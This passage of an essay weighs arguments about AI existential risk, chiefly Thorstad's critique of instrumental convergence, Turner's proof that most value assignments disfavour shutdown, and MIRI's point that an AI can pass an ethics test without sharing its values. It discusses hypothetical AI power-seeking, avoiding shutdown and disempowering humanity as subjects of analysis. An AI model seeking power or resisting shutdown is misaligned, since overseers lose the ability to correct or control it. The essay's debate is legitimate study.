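Fantl thinks people may sometimes reject an argument without finding a flaw in it, but a skeptic who did so here would need strong support for his view from somewhere else. He could point out that past predictions of doom have failed. Carlsmith gives some weight to a similar point, that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong. This is a fair reason to lower one's estimate of the risk. But any record of human extinction predictions could contain only failures, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. The worried researchers also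 know about the failed predictions.

A better model for the sceptic is a philosopher who names the step he rejects. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, aims at Carlsmith's third and fourth claims. Their defenders usually appeal to instrumental convergence, and Thorstad distinguishes three versions of it:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to seek power.
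- Many are likely to seek so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

The argument for catastrophe depends on the last of these, but Thorstad thinks the usual defences support only the weaker ones. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

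Believers often reply that training could leave an AI without such scruples. They cite, for example, an agent that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Thorstad answers that these were very simple systems. When he told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research.

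This is weak evidence because, as MIRI had already pointed out, an AI can pass an ethics test without sharing the values the test is about. To learn what a system would do, researchers have to watch how it acts when it could gain something by causing harm, and they can't see that in a conversation.

Thorstad's criticism of the mathematical version is stronger. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain model, most ways of assigning value to outcomes favour keeping options open. For example, if an agent can reach four outcomes, one of which is shutdown, and we assign four different values to them at random, shutdown will be best only a quarter of the time. Mathematicians can check a proof like this much as diners check a bill.

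Thorstad disputes what the proof shows about real AI, not the proof itself, because developers don't choose an AI's values by shuffling them. A man who meets an old woman at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal, but it isn't luck that he helps her. Thorstad adds that the same reasoning predicts that an agent would prefer a large region of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, to almost anything else. If that prediction is right, developers have an easy way to make AI safe, and if it is wrong, counting outcomes doesn't tell us much about what an AI will do.

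Thorstad claims only that the leading defences fail, not that AI is safe. A reader who found him persuasive enough to halve Carlsmith's third and fourth probabilities would lower the overall estimate from 5% to 1.3%. He has given the *Rebuttal* that Sumner asked dissenters for, but he doesn't try to explain why people who know these objections are still worried.

Both sides have tried to explain why the other is wrong. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, suggests that many people wrongly dismiss the whole risk because they find it implausible that AI will escape control, and overlook how much easier AI could make it for people to create dangerous technologies. MIRI thinks that sceptics rely on misleading analogies, underestimate exponential growth and feedback loops, and overrate human intelligence. On the other side, Carlsmith says that the people he talks to about AI risk are heavily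 selected for being worried about it, and Garfinkel suspects that such selection inflates the average estimate of the risk among people who have studied it.

These examples could meet the demand for an explanation if someone tested them. MIRI's is the hardest to use as it stands, because judging whether sceptics overrate human intelligence requires taking a side on what AI will be able to do. Selection is easier to test. Researchers could pay a random sample of scientists to study the arguments and the best replies for a month, then compare their estimates with those of a similar group who hadn't. If the scientists came away much less worried than the people who chose the field, selection would explain part of the believers' confidence. If they came away much more worried than their colleagues, the sceptics would have to explain why.
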